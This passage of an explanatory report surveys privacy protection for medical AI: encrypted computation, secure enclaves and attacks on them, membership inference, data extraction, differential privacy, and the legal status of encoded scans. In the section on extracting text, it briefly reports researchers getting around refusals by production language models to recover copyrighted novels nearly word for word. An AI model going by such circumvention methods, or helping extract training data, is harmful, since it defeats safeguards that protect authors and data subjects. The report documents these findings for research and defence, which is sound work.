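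These speeds are acceptable for some medical uses. In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, Soin, Bhatu and colleagues ran a chest X-ray model on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India. The model's vendor never saw the images, and the sites never saw the model. The diagnoses were about as accurate as they were without the privacy protection. A hospital could use this method to check a company's model on its own patients before buying it.

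### Protecting only part of the network

Because full protection takes so much computation, some designs protect only the parts that seem to need it. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a server multiplies the owner's encrypted data by a public model's parameters, while the owner performs the non-linear operations and keeps the adapter on its own computer. This avoids running softmax under encryption, but the owner has to take part in every training step.

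In *TL++* (2026), the data owners run the first layers themselves and split the results into shares for two servers that must not collude. One of the servers sees the labels, which may be the most sensitive part of the data if they are patients' diagnoses. The arithmetic is exact only if the servers' part of the network is linear, and non-linear steps need extra protocols.

Any information that a design leaves unprotected may reveal what it was meant to hide. Xie and colleagues examined three systems in which a company trains its secret adapter on a data owner's records. The systems hide the records from the company but show the data owner some intermediate results, such as the model's scores for its own texts. The data owner could use these results to build a copy of the adapter. In the system that revealed the most, one training step on 32 texts was enough to build a copy that agreed with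 the original on 99.2% of test inputs. Copies built from scores alone agreed on about 94%. These figures overstate the leak on the three easier tasks, where a model that the data owner trained alone agreed with the adapter on up to 92.2% of inputs. On the hardest task, however, the copies agreed on 83% to 93%, compared with at most 72.4% for the data owner's own model.

The systems' security proofs still hold despite the attack. They allow the data owner to see the intermediate results, so they do not cover what the owner can work out from them.

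### A proof and a few failed attacks

*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues) protects an already trained image classifier by encrypting only part of it. A company encrypts a few of the model's filters (small pattern detectors in its first layers), chosen so that the model works badly without them, and sends the whole model to a hospital. The hospital runs the model on its own scans. It multiplies the outputs of the encrypted filters by random numbers to disguise them, then sends them to the company, which decrypts them and sends them back. With five of the 22 filters in a digit recogniser encrypted, processing 5,000 images took 190 seconds, compared with 5,647 seconds for a fully encrypted model.

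Reading the encrypted filters without the key is provably at least as hard as solving Ring-LWE, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. This guarantee covers every possible attack, including unknown ones, but it depends on that belief being correct and on the keys being large enough. Mihara estimates that the best known attack on the settings in the digit experiment would take about 2¹²⁹ operations. For an earlier system, ReBoot, the estimate is about 2¹²¹, below the usual target of 2¹²⁸.

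The proof does not rule out a hospital replacing the missing filters with new ones. Ren and colleagues tested this by retraining the partly encrypted models on a small number of labeled images.

| Images | Model with the key | Without the encrypted filters | After retraining on 1,000 images | New model trained on 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 82.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
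| Traffic signs | 94.3% | 38.0% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.5% | 24.9% | 58.2% | 49.9% |

These figures are for the stronger of two settings. With fewer filters encrypted, retraining brought the traffic-sign model back to 92.7% accuracy, less than two points below its accuracy with the key. Whether the protection is good enough therefore depends on the data, the number of encrypted filters and how many labeled images the hospital has. A better retraining method might recover more accuracy.

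The hospital's scans have the same kind of protection. Ren and colleagues tried two published methods of reconstructing images from the disguised outputs, and both failed. That result covers only those two methods, and there was similar evidence for NeuraCrypt before other researchers attacked it.

Ren and colleagues also found a problem with the company's decryption service. A dishonest hospital could send in the encrypted filters as if they were outputs and get them back decrypted. The remedy is an extra layer, known only to the company, that scrambles whatever the company sends back.

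### Decrypting only inside a chip

Protected hardware is much faster than either kind of cryptography because the processor calculates on unencrypted data, in a sealed-off area called an enclave. The chip encrypts whatever the enclave writes to the computer's main memory and decrypts it only when the enclave reads it back, so someone who runs the machine and inspects its memory should see only encrypted data.

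Before a hospital sends any records, it asks the chip for an attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave has loaded. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for the program it has reviewed. If they match, it sends its records, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The hospital still has to trust the chip's maker. Intel manages the key that signs its attestations, while each AMD chip has its own key, which AMD certifies, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026).

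Attestation proves which code the chip loaded but not that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out. A program that sent every X-ray to a public website would also get a valid attestation. Someone the owners trust therefore has to read the code, which is possible in Google's system because its programs are published.

The owners also have to trust whoever physically controls the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the technology does not protect against invasive attacks on the hardware. A cloud company usually both runs the software that manages the machine and houses the machine itself. The chip protects the owners from the company's software, but they still have to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware.

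### Attacks on the chips

In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a small device placed between the computer's memory and its socket. TEE.fail records the encrypted data that pass through, while Battering RAM makes several memory addresses point to the same location in memory. Both work because the chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can exploit repetitions. A similar mistake had allowed a network to learn from encrypted handwritten digits.

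*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that attackers could use TEE.fail to extract an Intel key that is part of the attestation system. If attackers can sign attestations, a hospital can no longer tell a real enclave from an ordinary computer.

The same paper reports that AMD has introduced mitigations for some aspects of the memory attacks. A complete fix requires changing the processor's encryption circuits, which software updates cannot do. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks because it encrypted data differently on every write.

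These attacks need someone to open the machine and install the device, so a guarded data centre is much safer than an office. Two hospitals that want to train together should be wary of an enclave in one hospital's own server room, because that hospital would be holding the records the enclave is meant to protect from it. A large cloud provider has less interest in the records and more to lose by reading them. But the hospitals have then chosen an outside body to hold their data, even if it can read the data only by breaking open its own machines.

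*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrates an attack that needs only software. It exploits flaws in the firmware and design of AMD's Milan server chips, launched in 2021, to extract the secret from which a chip derives its attestation key. An attacker who has that secret can make an outdated machine appear fully updated. A data owner can refuse to send data to Milan machines, but only if it knows about the attack and checks which chip signed the attestation.

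## What does the finished model give away?

Multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption and protected chips hide the records during training, but the owners still receive a model that depends on those records. These methods provide physical privacy but not functional privacy, so a model that leaks would leak just as much if the owners had trained it under perfect encryption. An adversary can extract information by using the finished model, without access to encodings or updates. Every participating owner can use the model, and so can any customer if the owners sell access.

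### Was this patient in the training data?

A membership inference attack determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from blood tests how well a cancer treatment will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so showing that someone was in the data reveals the diagnosis.

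The attack works because models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on. High confidence alone is weak evidence, since any model will be confident about an easy X-ray. The adversary trains reference models on similar data, some with the target record and some without, and compares their confidence scores for it. Suppose models trained on an X-ray give it an average score of 3, and models trained without it give it an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's score is 2.8, the X-ray was probably in its training data. A model that trained on this X-ray will score it higher than one that didn't about 92% of the time, so the attack's AUC for this record is 0.92. For a more ordinary X-ray, the averages might be 2.1 and 2.0, which gives an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

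Knolle and colleagues calculated this figure for each patient in seven medical datasets, training 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients. Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but for a small group of patients it was almost always right. Larger models exposed more patients. On a collection of skin photographs, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for none of the images with the smallest model, but for one in ten with a large model that also diagnosed much better.

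Unusual records were the most exposed. Among the most vulnerable 1% of mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common as in the whole dataset, even though the models were trained only to predict breast density. This is a problem for rare diseases, where data owners have the most reason to train together.

An adversary usually needs a copy of the record to run the attack, but for some emergency patients, age, sex, main complaint and vital signs were enough. The attack also needs little computing. Knolle and colleagues attacked two published chest X-ray models using a single existing model for comparison and no graphics processor, and reached average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The non-members came from a different hospital than the members, which may have changed the result, though a real adversary would often be in the same position. Federated and swarm learning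 don't protect against the attack, because it targets the finished model.

Owners can reduce the risk by choosing a simpler model. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained small classifiers on top of a fixed image model and attacked them. On Stanford's chest X-rays, the average attack AUC was 0.694 with a single layer and 0.907 with an extra hidden layer. The share of patients for whom the attack reached an AUC of 0.9 rose from 1.4% to 59.6%. The extra layer did not improve diagnosis on this task, where the diagnostic AUC was 0.772 without it and 0.766 with it.

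Language models seem to be harder targets. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known membership inference attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Because AUC is an average, a few records could still be badly exposed.

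### Getting text back out

Extraction recovers training data from a model's output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim, and Grok 3 returned 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers got around the refusals, Claude returned 95.8% of the novel, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. Most attempts on other books recovered no more than 10%.

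A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, in copies and quotations, whereas a patient's letter may appear only once. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction increases sharply with repetition, but that the number of repetitions at which this increase begins varies a lot between models and between training runs. Owners therefore can't assume that any particular number of repetitions is safe. Deleting duplicate letters would help, but a patient's name and address may still appear in dozens of different letters.

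An owner can also extract the other owners' data. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five organisations that used federated learning to adapt a language model to Chinese legal documents. One organisation prompted the joint model with the words that came before names, addresses and birthdays in its own files. It recovered up to 56.6% of the personal details that occurred only in another participant's files. As with the sentence-recovery attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, secure aggregation would not prevent this.

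This figure probably overstates the practical danger. It counts every correct detail the model produced, regardless of how many wrong ones it also produced, and the attacker has no list of true details to check them against. A model that produces thousands of plausible birthdays will get some right by chance. The documents were also public, so the language models may have seen some of them before the joint training.

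### Many datasets can fit the same model

Some attacks reconstruct records from the parameters alone. After long training, the parameters of certain yes-or-no classifiers equal a weighted sum of contributions from the training records nearest the boundary between "yes" and "no". Haim and colleagues recovered accurate copies of training images by searching for records whose contributions add up to the parameters.

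*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many sets of records can fit a trained model equally well. For example, a record with the value 50 and a weight of 3 contributes 150, and so do two records with the values 40 and 60 and a weight of 1.5 each (60 + 90). The two can replace the one if they get the same answer and activate the same parts of the network. An adversary could likewise merge two real patients into one who doesn't exist. If there are fewer training records than pixels in an image, for example, the false sets can be arbitrarily far from the true one. In experiments on artificial data and CIFAR images, the reconstructions were further from the real records when the attacker knew the range of the data less accurately.

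This offers owners only limited reassurance. An adversary who attacks a chest X-ray model knows what chest X-rays look like and what range their pixel values have. The proof also covers only one family of attacks on simple classifiers. In membership inference, the adversary already has a candidate record and only has to check whether it was in the training data, so it doesn't matter how many other datasets would fit.

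### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one record, however much the adversary already knows. It requires randomness in the training, so that the same data can produce many different models. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains a certain patient's record. For every possible set of outcomes, the probabilities must satisfy

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

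and the same must hold with the two datasets exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

At ε = 1, one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, leaving δ aside. An adversary who thought there was a 1% chance that a patient was in the data could raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. The table shows the limits for an adversary who starts at 50%.

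| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and known attacks usually fall well short of them. But the guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak, and an owner who chooses it is relying mostly on the limitations of current attacks.

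Differential privacy doesn't hide general facts. If a model shows that smokers are more likely to have a disease, it reveals something about every smoker, including those who were never in the data.

### How private training works

The standard method changes ordinary training in three ways. It limits each record's influence, adds noise, and keeps count of the privacy budget.

In each step, the computer picks a random batch of records and calculates separately how each one would change the parameters. If a change is longer than a fixed limit, the computer shortens it to that limit. Suppose the model has two parameters and the limit is 1. One record's change is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the computer divides it by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8). Another record's change is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 0.4).

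The computer then adds random noise in proportion to the limit, for example (−0.5, 0.8), to get (0.4, 1.2). It divides by the batch size of 2 and changes the parameters by (0.2, 0.6). The noise is about as large as the most any record could have contributed, so nobody can reliably tell whether a given record was there. Because the batch is so small, the noise also hides what the model should have learned. With 10,000 records in the batch, the useful part of the sum would be far larger and the noise no larger. This is the main reason private training needs large batches and large datasets. Google Research's *VaultGemma* post adds that noise makes training less stable and requires more computation.

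Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and training has to stop when the budget runs out. Ten steps with ε = 0.1 each use at most ε = 1 in total. Real training takes thousands of steps, but more careful accounting gives a much lower total than simple addition, partly because each record is absent from most batches.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If ε is 1 per X-ray, a patient with five X-rays has a total ε of up to 5, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 148 instead of 2.7. Knolle and colleagues saw this effect in tests where private training reduced the attack's success for all patients but, at ε = 1 per record, left some more exposed than the limit for a single record allows. They recommend setting the budget per patient.

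### Who adds the noise?

A trusted third party can add noise once, when it trains the model. Without one, each owner can add enough noise to protect its own update before sending it. *DataGuard* (2026) describes federated learning that works this way, so the server receives only noisy updates. The owners don't have to trust the server, but together they add more noise than the model needs. Independent noise from n owners adds up to √n times the noise of one. With ten hospitals, the total is about 3.2 times as large as a trusted party's, and with the 6,500 phones in each of Google's training rounds, it would be about 81 times as large. The extra noise is less of a problem for hospitals than for phones, because a hospital can put thousands of records into each update without adding more noise.

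Secure aggregation removes most of the extra noise. Because the server sees only the total, each owner needs to add only a share of the noise. If the total needs noise with a standard deviation of 10, ten hospitals can each add noise of about 3.2, because the squares add up to 10². Daly and colleagues report that Google's old system worked this way. But if five of the ten hospitals collude by telling each other their noise and subtracting it, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 7.1, and the other five have less protection than they agreed to. In Google's new system, the published program adds all the noise inside the protected hardware.

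Someone must also check that the noise is actually added. According to *DataGuard*, an owner that runs another company's training software can't assume it adds the noise correctly, and if a trusted authority checks and signs the code, it must do so again after every change.

### What privately trained models can do

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, privately from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2, with δ at about one in ten billion. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 processors, with about 518,000 pieces of text in each step. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without privacy.

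| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now gives about the quality that ordinary training gave five years earlier. Gemma 3 has a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole gap in quality between them. To test for memorisation, the team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every Gemma model trained without privacy did so at a measurable rate.

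VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers each 1,024-token piece of text, not a whole document or a person. Some documents occur up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For text that occurs seven times, ε could be as high as 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of more than a million. The most repeated text therefore has the weakest guarantee, and it is also the easiest to extract.

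Diagnostic models lose less performance if they start from a suitable public model. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for five findings on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They compared starting points under a privacy budget of ε ≤ 1 per X-ray. The figures are average diagnostic AUCs.

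| Starting point | Without privacy | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Everyday photographs, without labels | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Chest X-rays, trained privately | 0.84 | 0.77 |

A model already trained on chest X-rays has less to learn from the private data, so the noise harms it less. The best starting point was trained on 153,255 X-rays from another hospital, but the privacy budget doesn't cover those patients. The last row shows how much performance drops when they are protected as well.

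Differential privacy reduced performance most on small datasets. On the smallest, with 12,000 training X-rays, the model pretrained on labeled everyday photographs fell from 0.89 to 0.59, while the one pretrained on chest X-rays fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. Owners with few records have a second reason to train together, since a model trained on a larger joint dataset loses less performance at the same level of privacy. The loss also varies by task. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, cites a fall in AUC from 0.997 to 0.92 on abdominal CT scans at ε = 0.5, and a fall in accuracy from 69.1% to 43% on close-up images of skin at ε = 3.

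The live test of Google's phone keyboard showed that a tighter budget need not make a model noticeably worse. The budget there covers a whole phone, which is stricter than covering a single X-ray. Daly and colleagues state it in zCDP, a different scale, on which the new English model has a budget of 0.215 and the old one 0.641. With δ at one in ten billion, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old, so the threefold improvement in zCDP cuts ε by less than half. The keyboard could work well under this budget because it learned from 11.8 million uploads, which no group of hospitals studying a rare disease will ever have.

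## What happens if a published encoding is broken years later?

A hospital that has published encodings of its scans can't withdraw them, because other people already hold copies. Anyone who breaks the encoding ten years later can run the attack on the old files. By contrast, a data owner that discovers a leak in its model can usually stop offering the model and train a better one.

### Why a new key doesn't help

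If a published encoding is broken, the hospital cannot withdraw it, because the encoded scans and their labels stay on the computers of everyone who downloaded them. A new key protects only the scans encoded from then on. Most security failures, by contrast, can be repaired. A vendor can patch a flaw in a hospital's patient portal, which stops adversaries who have not yet used it, and the hospital can change a leaked password.

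In their paper attacking NeuraCrypt, Carlini and colleagues write that a published dataset has to stay private essentially forever, and that an attack could do significant harm even a decade later. If someone extended their attack to work without any of the original scans, everything a hospital had already released would lose its protection.

An encoding of medical data may have to stay secure for a century. HIPAA protects a patient's records until 50 years after death, so if a 30-year-old has an X-ray today and lives to 80, the X-ray is protected for 100 years. Nobody knows how likely a given encoding is to fail in any one year, but even small yearly risks add up. If the risk were 2% a year, the encoding would have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting 100. Researchers broke InstaHide and NeuraCrypt in the same year each was published.

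Some records become less sensitive as they age. Few people would mind if a stranger saw an X-ray of a wrist they broke 40 years ago. A record of an inherited disease can stay sensitive for longer, because it also reveals something about the patient's children.

### Dropping a scheme at the first weakness

Cryptographers often discard a system as soon as anyone shows a weakness in it, however small, because attacks only get better. The attack on NeuraCrypt, for example, built a weak signal up into a complete break. Carlini and colleagues want designers of encodings to do the same. They also say people should assume any new scheme is as broken as the first two unless its designers supply strong evidence otherwise, and they reject "best-effort" privacy for medical images altogether.

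Taken literally, the rule would exclude almost every encoding. According to the theorems of 2020, an adversary can always do better than chance in the distinguishing game against an encoding that anyone can run and that supports many different tasks. Judging a scheme against the privacy it promises would be more workable, and Carlini and colleagues do ask designers to state exactly what privacy they offer. People could still disagree about whether a scheme had kept its promise. In the tests of Syfer, for example, the adversary did slightly better than chance on one diagnosis. A cryptographer might reject the scheme on that result, while a hospital might reasonably wonder whether the difference was noise.

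### HAWK, a scheme that could be withdrawn

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its stated sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

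HAWK disguises a very regular lattice (a grid of points in a space with many dimensions) so that it is hard to recognise. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they did not know whether anyone could find one. The model found such a symmetry, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original security, but HAWK would lose much of its advantage over its rivals.

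Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it on July 28, 2026. HAWK stopped being a candidate the next day, according to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page now lists it as withdrawn by its team. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, described the scheme as less secure than hoped but not completely broken. Withdrawing it anyway is close to the custom that Carlini and colleagues recommend, and this was easy to do because nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user had to change anything.

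If a widely used signature scheme is broken, people can stop accepting the old signatures and sign important documents again with a better method. This exposes no old secrets, because signatures don't hide anything. Encodings are more like encrypted messages, which an adversary can record now and decrypt if the encryption fails later. But an adversary has to intercept encrypted messages, while anyone can download the encodings a hospital publishes.

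HAWK also had much more scrutiny than most encodings get. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Ducas as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. His colleague Daan van Gent, who had been working on one of them, thinks only one modest step was missing, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. So AI probably didn't bring the break forward by much. It may matter more for schemes that few people have studied. Anthropic expects language models to find weaknesses in many under-reviewed ciphers, and an encoding that one research group proposed and nobody else has tried to break has had less review than most ciphers.

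Cryptographers can also get early warning of a break by attacking weakened versions of a cipher, which shows how much margin the full version has. AES scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and Claude Mythos Preview made the best attacks on a 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster. These attacks are still far too slow to use, and the full cipher is unaffected. NeuraCrypt had no such margin, because adding layers did not stop the attack on it.

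### The case for publishing now

The harm from a future attack is uncertain, while patients could benefit from better models today. Yala and colleagues, who designed Syfer, call data sharing a key bottleneck for medical AI that works fairly for everyone. A hospital that waits for a perfectly private encoding could wait indefinitely. Yala and colleagues argue that perfect secrecy is the wrong standard, because the HIPAA standard is based on whether someone can identify the patients. They consider their tests a worst case, since a real adversary would not have every original scan.

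This argument is strongest for data that the hospital could lawfully release unencoded. MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, is available to researchers as ordinary images with identifying details removed, under an agreement not to identify anyone. If a hospital removed the same details and then encoded the images, an adversary who broke the encoding would get X-rays without names. The encoding could only have helped, unless the hospital had relied on it to publish more widely or to include more sensitive labels.

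The argument is weaker for rare diseases. If a region has 200 patients with a condition, a scan with the diagnosis and the hospital's name attached may be enough for a neighbour or someone who knows the family to identify the patient. Owners of rare-disease data also have the most to gain from joint training. But if they don't publish encodings, they lose only the advantage encodings have over the next best method, such as federated learning. Syfer sacrifices most of the benefit of having more data, so publishing encodings made with it may offer no advantage at all.

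### Pseudonymised data in the European Union

Under the GDPR, data are pseudonymised if nobody can link them to a person without additional information, which the owner keeps separately and protects. Encoded scans could fit this description, with the key and the original scans as the additional information. Pseudonymised data are often still personal data, and in September 2025 the EU's highest court clarified when they count as personal.

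EDPS v SRB arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with a code in place of each name. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed. A lower court annulled the supervisor's decision. The Court of Justice of the EU then set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

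In the full judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the court rejects the view that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everyone. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which could link each one to its author. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could not undo the pseudonymisation or identify the authors in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other data. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the court interprets "personal data" the same way under the GDPR.

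A hospital that publishes encodings is in the SRB's position. It has the original scans, so the encodings are personal data for the hospital, and it needs a legal ground for publishing them. Deleting the key would probably not change this as long as the hospital keeps the originals, since the attack on NeuraCrypt recovered the key from originals and their encodings. The court also held that an owner must tell people, when it collects their data, who may receive it. This duty is assessed from the owner's point of view, so it applies even if the recipient could not identify anyone. So a hospital would have to tell patients at the time of the scan that anyone in the world may receive an encoded copy.

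The recipients' position is less settled, because anyone can download a public file. The court said that data which look impersonal can become personal when their owner makes them available to others who have means "reasonably likely" to identify someone. The data are then personal for those recipients and indirectly for the owner. An insurer with a file of named X-rays may be able to identify patients if a matching attack exists, while a small developer with no other medical data may be unable to identify anybody.

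What counts as reasonably likely depends on cost, time and available technology. The risk is insignificant if the law forbids identification or if identification would take disproportionate effort. A new attack can therefore change the legal status of an unchanged file. Matching the NeuraCrypt challenge took a few hours of computing, which hardly seems disproportionate. A developer that downloaded encodings when the GDPR did not cover them could be holding personal health data some years later, and the hospital may have no record of who that developer is.

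The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, except where erasure would seriously impair research. If an owner must erase data it has made public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data. A hospital can delete its own copy and post a notice, but it can't make anyone act on the notice.

### Changes under discussion

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the court's reasoning to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposed text, quoted in the National Law Review, information would not necessarily be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The member states were not convinced, and a leaked draft from February 2026 dropped the new definition, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In September, *EU governments revise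 GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) described another draft, which kept the general definition but did not treat pseudonymised data as personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. It keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation standards, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. An earlier Council of the EU paper describes a new article that would have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. The member states still had to negotiate the law with the European Parliament.

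None of these versions would help the publishing hospital much, since it could still identify its own patients. They would mainly give developers more certainty. An official opinion with concrete criteria could be more useful to hospitals, because it might show what kind of evidence an encoding needs.

### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA's restrictions don't apply to de-identified health information, which hospitals can produce in two ways. Under the first, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and full-face photographs, and must not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. Under the second, a qualified expert determines and documents that the risk of identification is "very small", considering who is expected to receive the data and what other information is reasonably available to them.

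The first route doesn't require encoding, so a hospital can use it to release ordinary X-rays. A hospital that encodes its images still has to remove the identifiers, because names or dates printed in the corner of a scan would remain in the data in encoded form, and a model or an adversary might recover them.

Under the second route, an encoding can count as part of the protection, but the expert's task is difficult when the expected recipient is the whole world. Yala and colleagues equate HIPAA's standard with preventing anyone from matching originals to encodings. This is stricter than the law in one way, because few recipients have the originals, but it is also narrower, because an adversary could identify a patient from the published labels without matching any images. An expert would have to consider both the matching risk and the risk from the labels.

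HIPAA, the US health privacy law, accepts a small risk that patients will be identified, judged when the data is released. According to guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, some experts put an expiry date on their findings because technology and the available information change. After that date, the hospital needs a new review for future releases, but the guidance doesn't treat data already released as unprotected. So a hospital that followed the rules might not be liable if someone later broke its encoding, but its compliance wouldn't protect its patients. HIPAA mostly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't cover a stranger who downloads the files and identifies someone.

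### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 prohibits or restricts certain commercial transactions that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The rule applies even if the data are anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified or encrypted, so it would almost certainly cover encoded scans.

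The threshold for health data is more than 10,000 people within 12 months. MIMIC-CXR has more than 60,000 patients, so an encoded collection of that size would be well above it. The threshold for human genomic data is only 100 people. Results of genetic tests count as genomic data, so labels that name a patient's mutation probably do too. The collagen VI project had 90 patients at two sites, one of them in London, and would have been just below the genomic threshold.

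The rule is aimed at sales, licences and similar deals, and it excludes data already lawfully public in open repositories. A hospital that posts its encodings free for everyone therefore appears to fall outside the rule, even though this gives the listed countries the same access as everyone else. A hospital that licenses its encodings for a fee can't license them to a company the rule covers, and its contract with any other foreign company must forbid passing the data on to the listed countries or to people tied to them. The hospital must also report violations it learns of, but it has no reliable way to trace the copies.
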